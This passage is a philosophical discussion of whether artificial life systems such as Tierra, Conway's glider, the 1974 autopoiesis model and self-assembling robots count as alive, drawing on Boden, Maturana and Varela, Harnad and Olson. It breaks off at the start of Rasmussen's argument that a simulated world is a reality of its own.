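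Enzymes are an example of such controls. They determine which reactions take place in a cell, including those that release energy, and the cell uses some of that energy to replace enzymes as they wear out. Ruiz-Mirazo and his co-author later called this kind of organisation "basic autonomy". *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* describes metabolism as the main expression of the constructive side of basic autonomy, in which a system generates the constraints that control its own internal flow of matter and energy.

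Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo conclude that the "computational metabolisms" of their time necessarily differed from real ones because they worked through different kinds of causes and mechanisms. Tierra may illustrate what they mean. Its operating system schedules when each program runs, but no program produces or maintains the operating system. A cell's energy supply, by contrast, soon fails if the cell stops making enzymes.

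A defender of Tierra could say that the operating system is more like the sun, which no plant maintains, and that a program's real controls are its own instructions, which determine how it uses each turn. The imagined self-repairing programs would maintain their instructions. But the processor's circuits, not the instructions, channel the energy, and they would work the same way if the soup were empty. The disagreement is again about whether a living thing has to maintain something material or only a pattern.

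Researchers have not settled on a definition since. Lauber, Flamm and Ruiz Mirazo (2021), in *Minimal metabolism*, say that scientific interest in metabolism had grown remarkably over two decades without much theoretical discussion of what counts as one. Artificial life researchers still use "metabolism" for processes inside programs. For instance, *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) is about networks in an artificial chemistry, a program whose rules stand for chemical reactions. In Boden's third sense, these networks would be models of metabolisms.

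### Robots that take in parts

Boden's third sense also excludes the robots that people envisaged when she wrote in 1998. She grants that these robots use real energy and that some are autonomous in a significant sense, especially those whose designs have evolved over thousands of generations. But she doesn't think they have bodies, because to her a body is the physical side of a living system, which the system's own metabolism creates and maintains. By the same test, a pacemaker is not a living part of the person who has one.

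Some later robots come closer to having a metabolism. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from bars that have their own batteries, lengthen and shorten, and join at the ends with magnets. They count growth as robot metabolism only if the robot uses its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same parts, and takes in only energy and other robots or robot parts.

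In one experiment, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The two shapes joined and folded into a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. On a slope, this made it over 66 per cent faster than a plain tetrahedron. In another experiment, a robot of this kind dropped a "dead" bar and replaced it with one it found nearby.

These robots add matter to their bodies and replace failed parts, which Grey Walter's tortoises could not do. But a person controlled the robots from a keyboard, and they don't make any of their parts. The bars were ready-made and already charged. Animals also take in some ready-made materials, such as vitamins, but they break down most of their food and build their own molecules from it. Replacing a bar is more like receiving a transplant than like healing. By Boden's standard the robots are not alive, though they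 make it easier to imagine a machine that would be.

Boden would accept such a machine as possibly alive if it regulated itself through some biochemistry, perhaps an exotic one. She doesn't object to the idea that people could make living things, only to the idea that life could exist without a body. She thinks this biochemistry might not have to be based on carbon, although carbon may be the only element that forms enough complex and stable molecules. *Alien life* (Boden, 2003) applies the same three senses of metabolism to the question of how we would recognise life from elsewhere.

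### Dormant seeds and spores

A frozen seed or spore can last for centuries without any obvious activity. If it is alive during that time but has no metabolism, then a living thing doesn't always need one.

Boden points out that some minimal metabolism may continue even then, as it does in hibernating animals. But if biochemists found that metabolism sometimes stops completely, she would accept the result, because it isn't clear that the third sense requires self-maintenance to be continuous. We already talk about "suspended animation", and we don't regard a spore as dead if it could metabolise again in suitable conditions.

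Accepting this changes the criterion from having a metabolism to being able to have one. That seems reasonable as long as the ability belongs to the spore itself. A heap of the right chemicals isn't alive, even though a sufficiently skilled chemist could assemble it into a metabolising cell. A spore needs only the right conditions, because its membranes and enzymes are already in place. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who developed the theory of autopoiesis, are stricter than Boden and count any interruption of a system's self-production as its death. They would apparently have to say that a completely inactive spore is dead, and that something comes to life when it germinates.

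A dormant spore remains alive because it keeps its ability to metabolise. Simulated organisms can also seem dormant. If someone saved the example world to a disk, switched off the computer, and loaded the file a year later, a prey animal with 6 units of energy would carry on from the same square. Unlike the spore, though, the prey could not metabolise even before the computer was switched off.

### Could life do without metabolism?

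Boden also considers whether we could drop metabolism from the concept of life. The list of properties that define life isn't fixed. Many biologists would add evolution, even though requiring it has odd consequences, and Langton suggested that lambda, a measure of a system's order and novelty, falls within a narrow range for all living things. If we can add properties to the list, perhaps we can also remove metabolism. We could still say that living things must be physical, and that all known life has a metabolism, without saying that life requires it.

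Boden thinks it would be a mistake to drop metabolism as a requirement for life. She argues that we need strong scientific reasons to overrule our intuitions about what life is. There are scientific reasons to overrule them about evolution, though she leaves open whether those reasons are strong enough. But science supports the intuition that living things must have a metabolism, since biochemistry suggests that anything with a body to maintain will inevitably have one. She believes the only reason to drop the requirement is the functionalist view that life is entirely a matter of abstract organisation. Relying on that view would beg the question, because it is what the dispute is about.

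This argument works well for things with bodies. But biochemists study things with bodies, so their results can't show that nothing could be alive without one. Ray could reply that Boden herself begs the question by assuming that every living thing has a material body to maintain.

Even so, Ray's side seems to bear most of the burden of argument. The uncontroversial examples of living things all have a metabolism or, like dormant spores, can resume one. Someone who calls Tierra's programs alive is extending the word to things that have no metabolism, and needs a good reason. The programs' evolution is a reason, but unlike metabolism, it doesn't explain the difference between a living lion and a dead one.

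A functionalist could still require metabolism by defining it without mentioning chemistry, as a thing's use of a limited resource to maintain its own organisation. Tierra's programs would still fail this test, because they do almost nothing to keep themselves intact. The prey in the example world would fail too. A program that repaired its own code might pass.

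## The case that a living thing must build and maintain itself

A program that repaired its own code would have something in common with a cell, which constantly replaces its own parts. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined life by this ability, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making".

In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer sorts the usual scientific definitions of life into lists of ingredients, such as particular molecules, and lists of characteristics, such as growth and self-replication. Maturana and Varela instead asked how the parts of a living thing must be related for it to exist as a single thing.

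### Autopoiesis

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components. The components must take part in the network that produced them and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

Their main example is a cell. Its enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. If the membrane were lost, the enzymes would drift apart and stop making it, and the membrane would wear away if the enzymes were lost. The cell's molecules are replaced over time, but the cell lasts as long as this cycle of production continues.

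Most machines make something other than themselves. A car factory produces cars, and builders produce the factory. Varela and colleagues call such systems allopoietic. Their own example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It consists partly of proteins that ribosomes made, but processes outside the ribosome put it together.

Autopoiesis is close to metabolism in Boden's third sense, in which an organism uses energy and matter to maintain its body. The main difference is that autopoiesis puts more emphasis on the boundary. Boden explains that Maturana and Varela would not count a cell's reactions as autopoietic if they took place in a test tube, because the glass would set the boundary.

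Critics have found things that seem to be autopoietic but not alive. Rennard gives the example of Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a layer of heated liquid. In *Computer Based Life*, Dorin (1996) gives the example of a whirlwind and concludes that a living system's processes must also be chemical. Neither example fits the definition very well. A whirlwind keeps its shape but doesn't make the air that flows through it, whereas a cell makes its enzymes. A critic could answer that the whirlwind's components are its currents, which help produce further currents. So whether something is autopoietic can depend on what we count as its parts.

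### Why reproduction and evolution are secondary

Varela and colleagues argue that reproduction can't be part of what makes something alive, because a unit has to exist before it can be reproduced. Evolution comes later still, because it needs reproduction.

Boden recounts Maturana and Varela's suggestion that the first cells may have been unable to reproduce. If the processes that maintained such a cell were spread throughout its interior, and some outside force broke it in two, each half could close up and keep maintaining itself. Cells that broke more easily in this way would leave more cells behind, and in time breaking would become a regular part of how cells work. Reproduction would then be universal among living things today even though the first ones lacked it.

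Like metabolism, autopoiesis is found in mules and could be found in organisms that can't evolve, and it stops when a lion dies. But a system either closes the circle of production or doesn't. Rennard objects that making autopoiesis the criterion of life therefore rules out half-living systems, although most biologists think life emerged gradually. Maturana and Varela could reply that a gradual process can have a sudden result, as when a slowly bulging soap film closes to form a bubble.

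### The 1974 model

Varela, Maturana and Uribe tested the idea with a computer simulation of something like a minimal cell. It takes place on a grid and has three kinds of particle: substrate, which is plentiful; catalysts, which are rare; and links, which form the membrane. The simulation repeats these operations:

1. Particles move at random to neighbouring squares. Catalysts and free links can push substrate aside, while substrate can only move into empty squares on its own.
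2. If a catalyst is next to two adjoining units of substrate, it turns them into one link. This leaves an empty square, and each catalyst can make at most one link per step.
3. Neighbouring links bond into chains that don't branch and can't turn too sharply. Bonded links stop moving.
4. Each link, free or bonded, has a small chance of breaking down into substrate.

Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links can't. If a chain happens to close around a catalyst, substrate can still get in, and the catalyst keeps making links that can't get out. When a link in this membrane breaks down, a free link may drift into the gap and bond with the loose ends. If none arrives in time, the catalyst may drift out, leaving nothing inside to make new links.

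The membrane needs about ten links to enclose any space, and the authors found that each link's chance of breaking down had to be below about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, the chance that at least one of ten links breaks down in a step is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 per cent. With twenty links it is about 18 per cent. Larger membranes therefore break more often, while a single catalyst can make only one link per step, so a membrane can't grow beyond a certain size. No rule sets this limit or refers to a cell or a membrane.

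More than twenty years later, McMullin and Varela (1997) built a new version and found that the published rules were not enough to get these results. The model also needed a rule that they rediscovered only by examining unpublished source code for an early version. This rule stops free links from bonding with one another near an existing chain. Without it, the spare links inside the membrane tend to bond with one another, and since bonded links can't move, they never reach a gap.

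Their version did produce cells that formed and persisted by themselves, so the main result holds. But it depended on a rule missing from the original description, and self-maintenance may be harder to achieve than the 1974 paper suggested. The missing rule is at least the same kind as the others, because it concerns how links bond and doesn't refer to cells.

### Is the simulated cell autopoietic?

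Varela and colleagues thought the simulated cell was autopoietic. In their view, the components could exist in any space, including a grid, as long as they were related in the right way. But according to Boden, neither Maturana and Varela nor Milan Zeleny, who later extended the model, regarded the cell as alive. They required a living thing to be autopoietic in physical space.

The simulated cell may not even be autopoietic on its grid. McMullin, in *Some Remarks on Autocatalysis and Autopoiesis*, concluded that none of the systems he had reviewed, including this one, seemed to be properly autopoietic. Nothing in the simulation makes the catalysts that produce the links. The last step of the 1974 paper's six-step test for autopoiesis accepts components that the system doesn't produce if they are permanent and necessary for producing the others. The simulated cell passes under this rule,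 but the claim that it makes itself is weaker than it is for a real bacterium, which makes its own enzymes.

Dorin's more general objection concerns the machine. Suppose someone built a grid out of separate electronic units, wired together, so that each square was a physical object. A pattern that maintained itself on this grid still wouldn't be autopoietic in physical space, because a manufacturer made the units and wires. Dorin allows that such patterns might count as "virtual life", but thinks it may be nonsensical to call them living organisms.

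He also claims that the parts of a program, unlike the parts of a body, don't affect one another. That seems too strong, because the voltages that represent a catalyst do affect the voltages that will represent a link. But they do so only through circuits that the simulated cell neither makes nor repairs.

A chemical version would avoid this difficulty. Varela and colleagues suggested using a liposome, a tiny bubble with a fatty membrane, in which reactions that could happen only inside the bubble would make the membrane's molecules. In *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin lists how computer models relate to such chemical work as one of the open problems.

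### The glider

A simpler example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, describes it as a solitaire pastime that people can play with counters on a large checkerboard. Each square, or cell, is either lit or unlit and has eight neighbours. A lit cell stays lit if two or three of its neighbours are lit, and otherwise goes out. An unlit cell lights up if exactly three of its neighbours are lit. All cells update at the same time, and there are no other rules.

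A glider is a pattern of five lit cells. In one of its shapes, three cells form a horizontal row, the fourth is directly above the right end of the row, and the fifth is diagonally above and to the left of the fourth. In the next step, three of these cells stay lit, two go out and two others light up. After four steps, the original shape reappears one square further along a diagonal, so the glider moves across the board while the cells themselves stay in place.

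Dorin argues that any recognisable, stable pattern in this game must be autopoietic within the game, because its own cells have to renew it at every step. This would include a square block of four lit cells, which stay lit forever because each has three lit neighbours. If a block counts, autopoiesis on a grid is very easy to achieve, and we learn little about life from it.

Beer's analysis of the glider describes more precisely what self-renewal involves. He counts the 17 unlit cells that touch the glider's lit cells as part of the glider, and treats them as its boundary. These cells matter because a glider needs some cells to stay unlit as much as it needs others to light up. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, defines a process as an application of Conway's rules to one cell and its neighbours. It lights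 the cell, puts it out, keeps it lit or keeps it unlit. The result helps determine which processes happen in the next step.

They traced these connections for a glider in any surroundings and found a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes affect only cells that the glider leaves behind. The others form a closed network, in which each process helps to bring about others in the network.

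In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) divides the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those that don't. A lit cell just outside the glider's boundary gives each boundary cell it touches one more lit neighbour. If a boundary cell goes from one lit neighbour to two, it stays unlit as before. If it goes from two to three, it lights up when it shouldn't, and the resulting pattern isn't a glider. Some disturbances don't destroy the glider but change which of its sixteen possible configurations comes next.

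Beer and his co-authors also counted every possible arrangement of a patch of 78 cells, which is large enough for a glider and two layers of surrounding cells. Their figures imply that only about 1 in 790 of the arrangements with a glider in the middle still have it after the next step. However, the count gives crowded arrangements the same weight as sparse ones, and a glider on an otherwise empty board goes on indefinitely.

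They use these results to distinguish two ways in which a model can set the limits of survival. The limits are extrinsic if the modeller imposes them, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a certain level. They are intrinsic if they follow from how the thing's own processes fit together. A glider, which they call a toy model of an emergent individual, has intrinsic limits, though they admit that the observer still has some choice. They treat a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation at all, and the limits would be different if they counted a glider that immediately re-formed as having survived. Gaul (2025) has since extended the analysis to a broader class of grid worlds.

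A glider is therefore a good example of something that exists only because its own activity renews it, but a much worse example of something that looks after itself. It cannot repair a damaged boundary, and it does not avoid blocks in its path.

### What is good or bad for a thing

Philosophers who discuss self-maintenance often call a system "autonomous" if it maintains itself by its own activity, so that some conditions are good or bad for its continued existence. Etxeberria (2004), in *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift*, explains that autopoiesis accounts for the identity of the individual that can be autonomous.

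Autonomy is meant to explain how anything could be good or bad for a thing itself. Oil is good for a car only because people want the car to run. Running doesn't keep the car in existence. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to carry on the processes that make it a bacterium, which would be true even if nobody cared about bacteria.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone doesn't explain how some conditions can be better than others for a living thing. A purely autopoietic system either carries on or falls apart, and nothing in the theory requires it to respond differently when it is close to falling apart. He proposed that living things also need adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether it is heading towards or away from the limit of its survival, and changes its state or its relation to its surroundings before it gets there. Many bacteria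 can swim towards sugar long before they starve, so conditions can be better or worse for them, and not only fatal or survivable.

A system can be adaptive without detecting the limit itself if it responds to something that usually accompanies danger, though this may fail in unusual surroundings. Beer and colleagues point out that whether a glider is about to perish depends partly on cells too far away to affect it yet. They cite earlier models of adaptivity in which the system had no access to the limit.

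The idea that what is good for a thing is whatever keeps it going has difficulties. A salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies would have lived longer if it had stayed in the sea. If its good is only to continue, spawning is bad for it, which seems wrong to many biologists, who would explain the salmon's behaviour by evolution. A candle flame also helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, but it would be odd to say that blowing it out is bad for it in the way that starvation is bad for a mouse. The salmon is the harder case for a defender of autonomy, who can exclude the flame by requiring a system to make the parts that control its flow of energy, as a cell makes its enzymes.

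Even if autonomy explains how things can be good or bad for a bacterium, showing that the bacterium feels anything requires a further argument about experience.

*From autopoiesis to self-optimization* says the later work drew clearer concepts, including adaptivity, from the original theory. That theory has had little influence on mainstream biology, which the paper attributes mainly to the difficulty of getting specific hypotheses from it.

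### Autonomy together with evolution

Other philosophers and biologists have brought evolution back into the definition. In 2004, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, Juli Peretó and Alvaro Moreno defined a living being as any autonomous system capable of open-ended evolution. They argue that such a system needs at least an active membrane, a way to store and transfer energy, and two kinds of large molecule. One kind speeds up reactions, as enzymes do, and the other stores information the organism can pass on, as DNA does.

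They combine the two because each seems to need the other. A system that maintains itself but keeps no records can't pass on improvements, so it is likely to stay simple. Records do nothing on their own, because something has to read them, copy them and supply the energy to do so. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024) pursue a similar idea mathematically in *Closing the Loop*, where they try to show in stages how simple reaction networks could evolve into systems that construct and interpret their own symbols.

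The combined definition fits bacteria well, but it again raises Boden's problem with mules, which maintain themselves but can't take part in evolution. Maturana and Varela's view seems to better explain what makes an individual alive, while the combined definition does more to explain how individuals as complex as mules came to exist.

### The prey in the example world

None of the four entries in a prey animal's record produces any of the others. The main program creates the record, changes it, keeps it apart from other records and eventually deletes it. Dorin makes the same point about PolyWorld, a more elaborate simulation whose creatures graze and defend themselves. Its designer, Larry Yaeger, specified the creatures in advance as data structures, so they don't produce their own parts even within the simulation. Dorin thinks Tierra's programs also fail to meet the requirement, because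 they don't maintain themselves.

Prey also die differently. The program deletes them at 0 because a programmer wrote that rule. The programmer could remove the rule, or have the program delete prey at 7 or only on every hundredth step, without having to change anything else about them. Beer and colleagues call this kind of limit extrinsic, and note that it is by far the most common approach in artificial life, for practical reasons.

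A glider, by contrast, perishes when the ordinary rules for lit and unlit cells no longer produce a glider. There is no separate rule for its death that someone could delete. Saving it would require changing the ordinary rules, which would also change everything else on the board.

| Case | What makes its parts | What makes its boundary | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey in the example world | The main program | The main program | A rule about animals at 0 energy |
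| Program in Tierra | Its parent, or the programmer | The operating system | The reaper |
| Cell in the 1974 model | Its catalyst makes the links; nothing makes the catalyst | Its links | A break that isn't repaired in time |
| Glider | Its own cells, under Conway's rules | Its own cells, under Conway's rules | Surroundings that disrupt the pattern |
| Bacterium | Its own reactions | Its own reactions | The breakdown of those reactions |

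More sophisticated behaviour wouldn't bring the prey much closer to maintaining themselves. Suppose prey with less than 3 units of energy could detect grass twice as far away. They would seem adaptive, since they would respond to danger before reaching the limit. But the programmer would still have chosen that limit, and going below it wouldn't damage anything the prey were maintaining.

The prey population fits this account of life better than individual prey do in one respect. It dies out when deaths exceed births for long enough, even though no rule refers to populations or extinction. It also persists only because new members keep replacing those that die. But it does not make its own boundary, and the main program still makes its members.

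### Laws that organisms did not make

A defender of the prey could reply that all organisms depend on laws they did not make. A bacterium didn't create the chemistry that holds its membrane together, and it would fall apart if that chemistry changed. We could regard the main program as the example world's laws of nature. Being deleted at 0 would then be as natural for prey as starving is for us.

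This reply is right that something can depend on laws and still maintain itself. The glider depends entirely on Conway's rules. But the rules of the example world do much more for the prey than Conway's rules do for the glider, or chemistry does for a bacterium. The laws of chemistry apply to molecules wherever they are, and none of them refers to bacteria. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) argues that how something is fragile depends on which aspects of it are hardwired from the start and which are emergent, and so would disintegrate without continual maintenance. Practically everything about a prey animal in the example world is hardwired.

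We can test this by removing every rule that refers to a thing and seeing what happens to the thing. The bacterium and the glider are unaffected because no rules refer to them. In the example world, removing every rule that refers to animals ends all movement, feeding, birth and death, and leaves only grass growing on squares.

The prey fail the criterion because they do nothing to keep themselves in existence, even when their energy is well above 0. The rule that they die at 0 matters less. If a strange law of nature destroyed any bacterium whose store of energy fell below a certain level, bacteria would still be autopoietic, because they would still build their membranes and replace their enzymes.

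The reply works much better for the glider and for the cell in the 1974 model. Their rules describe only small parts and treat those parts the same everywhere, much as chemistry does. The rule that links break down at random is simply given, but as far as we know, the rates at which radioactive atoms decay are too. If the cell and the glider don't really make themselves, it must be because a program's links and lit cells only represent parts, not because someone else wrote their laws.

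## Whether a simulated organism is an organism or a description of one

If the links and lit cells in a program only represent parts of a body, then perhaps a whole simulated organism only represents an organism. Unlike the objections about metabolism and self-maintenance, this one doesn't start from a definition of life. A computer model of a hurricane produces no wind, however detailed it is, and critics think that adding detail to a simulated lion likewise wouldn't make it alive.

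### Pattee on simulation and realisation

In the proceedings of the first artificial life conference, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished simulating a thing from realising it. He described simulation as "a mapping from observable aspects of the system to corresponding symbolic elements" (quoted by Hubert in *simulation*). A realisation is a functional replacement, which does the original's job. For example, a computer model of a heart represents the blood pressure and the width of each valve as numbers, while an artificial heart pumps blood.

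We judge a model of a heart by how closely its numbers match a real heart's, and an artificial heart by whether it keeps the patient alive. According to amahury's *trilogy relational biology I*, Pattee thought that a simulation's accuracy need have nothing to do with how well a realisation works. Some artificial hearts push blood in a steady stream, with no pulse, so they are poor likenesses of a heart but good pumps. Similarly, giving the prey in the example world bones, a gut and a thousand kinds of simulated cell would make them more accurate simulations of hares, but a real fox still couldn't live on them.

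What counts as realising life depends on what living things essentially do. Pattee's work on this concerned how symbols relate to matter, which he called the symbol-matter problem. Thompson (2012) lists several forms of the problem, including whether a living thing must combine a symbolic genotype (the stored description, such as DNA) with a material phenotype (the body that results from it), or whether life on Earth just happens to work that way. A cell uses the description in its DNA to build proteins, which do chemical work that no description could do.

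Tierra has no division between instructions and body, because the ancestor's 80 instructions copy themselves. That counts against Tierra if the division is essential to life. But it may not be essential, since many biologists think that early organisms used RNA both to store information and to speed up reactions. Still, that RNA was made of matter and did real chemistry.

Accounts of Pattee's view differ. Bedau counts him among those who ridicule the idea that a computer simulation could literally be alive. But Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, quotes him asking why we should restrict life to non-symbolic environments when we don't restrict it to carbon ones. Olson thinks Pattee took the possibility seriously without endorsing it. Both accounts could be right if Pattee ridiculed only the mistake of treating a simulation as a realisation, and left open whether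 a computer could contain a realisation.

### Harnad's aeroplane

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad more clearly rejects the idea of life inside computers, which he calls virtual life. He accepts the possibility of synthetic life, meaning artificial organisms that act in the physical world. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994), he imagines manufactured creatures that eat natural species, are eaten by them, and survive and reproduce among them. He thinks we would have no basis for denying that these creatures were alive, even if their proteins were mirror images of ours.

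In *Lively Flights of Fancy*, Harnad (1997) discusses virtual life by comparing living to flying. He describes a world where Boeing 747s grow on trees and nobody understands how they fly. One group of researchers tries to build a plane while another tries to simulate one. The simulation group succeeds first, and shows the public a virtual 747 taking off and doing tricks on a huge screen. The audience applauds until a child points out that it is only a cartoon plane. The simulated plane doesn't fly, although the simulation may contain every principle of flight and engineers might use it to build a plane that works.

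Harnad thinks people mistake simulated life for real life, but not simulated flight for real flight, because we can see whether something is flying but not whether it is alive. So nothing stops us from imagining that a simulated creature is alive. He suspects that people who imagine this are really imagining that the creature has a mind.

*Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual* (Harnad, 1993) recounts a conversation in which Langton challenged Harnad on this. Langton asked him to suppose that a computer simulated the early Earth so well that simulated life evolved, then simulated mammals, and eventually a simulated Langton and Harnad having the same conversation. If every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the simulation, Langton asked, how could anyone say that only one of them contained life?

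Harnad accepts that such a simulation is possible in principle, but argues that a counterpart of a property is not the property itself. A real furnace is hot however anyone interprets it, whereas a simulated furnace consists only of physical symbols and rules that operate on their shapes, and its heat exists only in our interpretation. Similarly, a perfectly accurate simulation of the solar system could predict where every planet will be, although it contains no planets and no gravity.

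This fits the example world well, because we can change the interpretation without changing the program. We could call the prey "firms", their energy "cash", the grass "customers" and the predators "corporate raiders". A firm with enough cash would then split in two, and a raider would seize a firm's cash and close it down. The processor would do the same thing as before, so nothing about the records makes them animals rather than firms.

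The same change would make less difference to Tierra. We could call its programs "songs", but they would still copy themselves. Harnad's argument rules out properties that exist only in our interpretation, and copying doesn't seem to be one of them. He also says that a complete physical description of a living thing would settle whether it is alive, although he thinks such a description would not settle whether it has a mind. If he is right about life, we should be able to find out whether Tierra contains it by looking at what physically happens in the computer and asking whether that is enough for life.

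### Which properties survive simulation?

A simulation sometimes has the property it simulates. A computer that simulates a person adding 6 and 3 gets 9 and has really added them, but a computer that simulates a person digesting a sandwich hasn't digested anything.

Games are another example. *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, by Silverman and Bullock, retells a story from John Casti, who wondered whether the underdog in one Super Bowl had just been lucky. He replayed the match many times in an American football computer game, and the underdog won more often than it lost. Silverman and Bullock point out that he may only have discovered what the game's programmers believed about football. In any case, the real teams didn't play again. But a chess program that plays against itself does play chess, because a game of chess needs only legal moves in the right order.

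In *Learning from Functionalism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) notes that a computer can calculate how a bridge responds to stress without being a bridge. Population geneticists have used computers in a similar way since the 1960s, without needing to suppose that the computers were alive. The question for strong artificial life is whether being alive is like supporting traffic, which a computer simulating a bridge can't do, or like adding, which a computer can do. According to Harnad, he and Sober both conclude that simulated creatures are not alive.

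An accepted theory of life might make the question easier to answer. Silverman and Bullock contrast artificial light, which is real light that people have made, with artificial lime flavouring, which only resembles the real thing, however good it tastes. We can class sunlight and lamplight together because physicists have a theory of light, but biologists have no comparable theory of life. Even without one, we can examine separately each activity that makes simulated organisms look alive.

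### Breeding, eating, dying and competing

When a prey animal breeds in the example world, the main program lowers its energy number and writes a new, similar record. This is a real change in the computer's memory, but the prey's record doesn't reproduce itself, because it contains no procedure for making another record. Its energy of 12 triggers a rule elsewhere in the program, much as a clerk might photocopy a form whenever the number at the top reaches 10.

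The ancestor in Tierra does contain such a procedure. If we delete it from one program, that program stops reproducing unless it can use a neighbour's, while the others keep reproducing. We can't do the same to a single prey animal, because it has no such procedure.

Tierra's organisms copy themselves, although Ray's remark that they would be nothing more than data on a real computer might suggest that the virtual computer copies them. The virtual computer is itself a program, with a loop that reads each instruction and carries it out. Unlike the main program in the example world, this loop has no step that copies an organism. It has a step that gives a finished copy its own processor, and many small steps such as adding, jumping and moving a single instruction. Only the organism contains the sequence that turns these steps into a copy. People have also written self-copying programs that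 run directly on real processors, including computer viruses. So self-copying is like addition, and a program that copies itself on a simulated machine has really copied itself.

Eating is more like digestion. A lion and a Venus flytrap eat differently, but both break down another organism's body and use what they get from it. When the predator in the example world caught a prey animal, its energy number rose from 8 to 12, but no part of the prey became part of the predator. Someone could reply that the number matters to the predator, because the program keeps its record only while the number is above 0, and so define eating as destroying something else to gain what one needs to keep existing. The predator eats by that definition, but the definition also covers a corporate raider that stays in business on the cash of the firms it closes down.

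Tierra's programs don't eat either. A hyper-parasite does take processor time from a parasite, but that is closer to theft than to a meal.

Only living things can die, so we would have to know that a simulated organism was alive before we could say it died. It still helps to ask what stops when the organism is removed. When a simulated predator catches prey that is stored as a record, the main program stops reading and changing that record, which did nothing by itself. Tierra's programs copy themselves, so a real process of self-copying ends when the reaper removes one.

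Competition loses the least when it is simulated, even in the example world. If two prey animals head for the same patch of grass, the first to arrive gains 4 units and the other has to look elsewhere. This selects for longer sight, and the selection is just as real whether we call the records animals or firms. But the grass is only an entry in a table, whereas Tierra's programs compete for real memory and processor time.

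The answer therefore differs for the two systems. The prey are descriptions of animals. Their records vary and undergo selection, but their breeding and eating are only labels for what the main program does. Tierra's programs are self-copying things, not descriptions of them, because they would copy themselves, compete and evolve even if nobody interpreted them as organisms.

This doesn't show that Tierra's programs are alive. Harnad counts growth, metabolism, heat and motion as more than symbol manipulation, and Tierra's programs have no metabolism in the sense Boden thinks life requires. But if they aren't alive, the reason is that self-copying and evolution are not enough for life. The objection that they are merely a simulation doesn't apply to them as it does to the prey.

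### What would the living thing be?

The philosopher Eric Olson argues that anyone who says a computer contains organisms should be able to say what sort of thing they are. He asks whether they are made of matter, where they are, and what prevents one from biting him. He considers four possible answers.

The answer Olson has heard most often is that the organism is a pattern of information, like a computer program considered apart from its copies. He objects that such a pattern can't change, whereas living things grow and eventually die. Damaging one copy of a program leaves the program itself, which is what its author holds the copyright in, unchanged. He adds that an elephant also embodies many patterns, so if patterns could be alive, there would be an informational elephant in addition to the physical one. Since the elephant's pattern comes with a physical animal, Olson expects a living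 pattern in a computer to come with a physical organism too.

A physical organism inside a computer would have to be made of the computer's materials. Olson describes it as a spidery thing of metal and silicon. Someone could see it by opening the machine, and it would leave behind a "wiry corpse" when the program stopped. This answer is strange, but he finds it the most defensible. The atoms in a bacterium are not alive individually, but its metabolism unites them into one living thing. Perhaps a sufficiently complex electronic process could do the same for some of the atoms in a computer.

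Another possibility is that the organism is the electronic process that running the program produces. But an elephant's metabolism is also a process, and it is as complex as a living process would need to be. If such processes are organisms, then the animal and its metabolism are two elephants where we thought there was one. An elephant's metabolism also can't exist without the animal it takes place in, so by analogy, a living process in a computer would require living hardware.

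Finally, someone could say that the organisms exist in a world of their own rather than in the computer, and that the screen shows us pictures of that world. Olson compares this to thinking that Tolkien created a real planet with hobbits on it by writing *The Hobbit*. A simulation does specify more than a novel. We can't work out from about 1,200 pages of Sherlock Holmes stories what Holmes would do in a new case, while the rules of an artificial life program generate a result for any starting point. But adding detail to a description doesn't make it more likely to be true of something, and if anything makes it less likely, because there is more to get wrong.

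Olson concludes that programming a computer could create life only by bringing parts of its hardware to life. He doesn't rule this out, calling it bold but not obviously absurd. For Tierra, though, it isn't clear which parts would be alive. All the programs take turns on one processor, so either every organism shares it or no organism includes it. The programs also don't hold their silicon together the way metabolism holds a bacterium together.

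Programs that move raise a further problem for this view. Suppose a program in Tierra copies itself, one instruction at a time, into the next 80 places in memory, and clears the old places as it goes. We would naturally say that the organism has moved, although the memory chips have stayed where they were. Olson says his hardware organisms could move only by taking in more of the hardware or giving some of it up. He could therefore describe this one as growing into new parts of the memory and withdrawing from old ones, roughly as mould creeps across a slice of bread.

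That description works less well if the operating system moves the whole program to another chip all at once, as it sometimes does to free up space. The program continues from the same instruction with the same contents. If the organism was a piece of silicon, it has apparently died and a different piece has come to life, though nothing in the program's activity has changed. In the example world, a prey animal can cross the entire grid while its record stays in the same memory cells, because only the number for its square changes. The operating system can also move the record of a prey animal that is standing still.

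If there are organisms in Tierra, they seem to be more like waves. A wave on a lake has a location, changes shape and dies away, so it is not an abstract pattern, but it doesn't consist of any particular water. Olson would presumably classify it as a process and object again that if such processes were organisms, there would be two elephants where we count one, the animal and its metabolism. A defender of Tierra could answer that the metabolism doesn't count as an animal because the elephant is a better candidate, whereas in a computer the process is the only candidate. But being the best candidate doesn't make something an organism, so the defender would still need a reason to think a process can be one.

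### A simulated world as a reality of its own

Some supporters of strong artificial life accept the separate worlds that Olson rejects. Steen Rasmussen's argument for them, which Rennard sets out in full, has six steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
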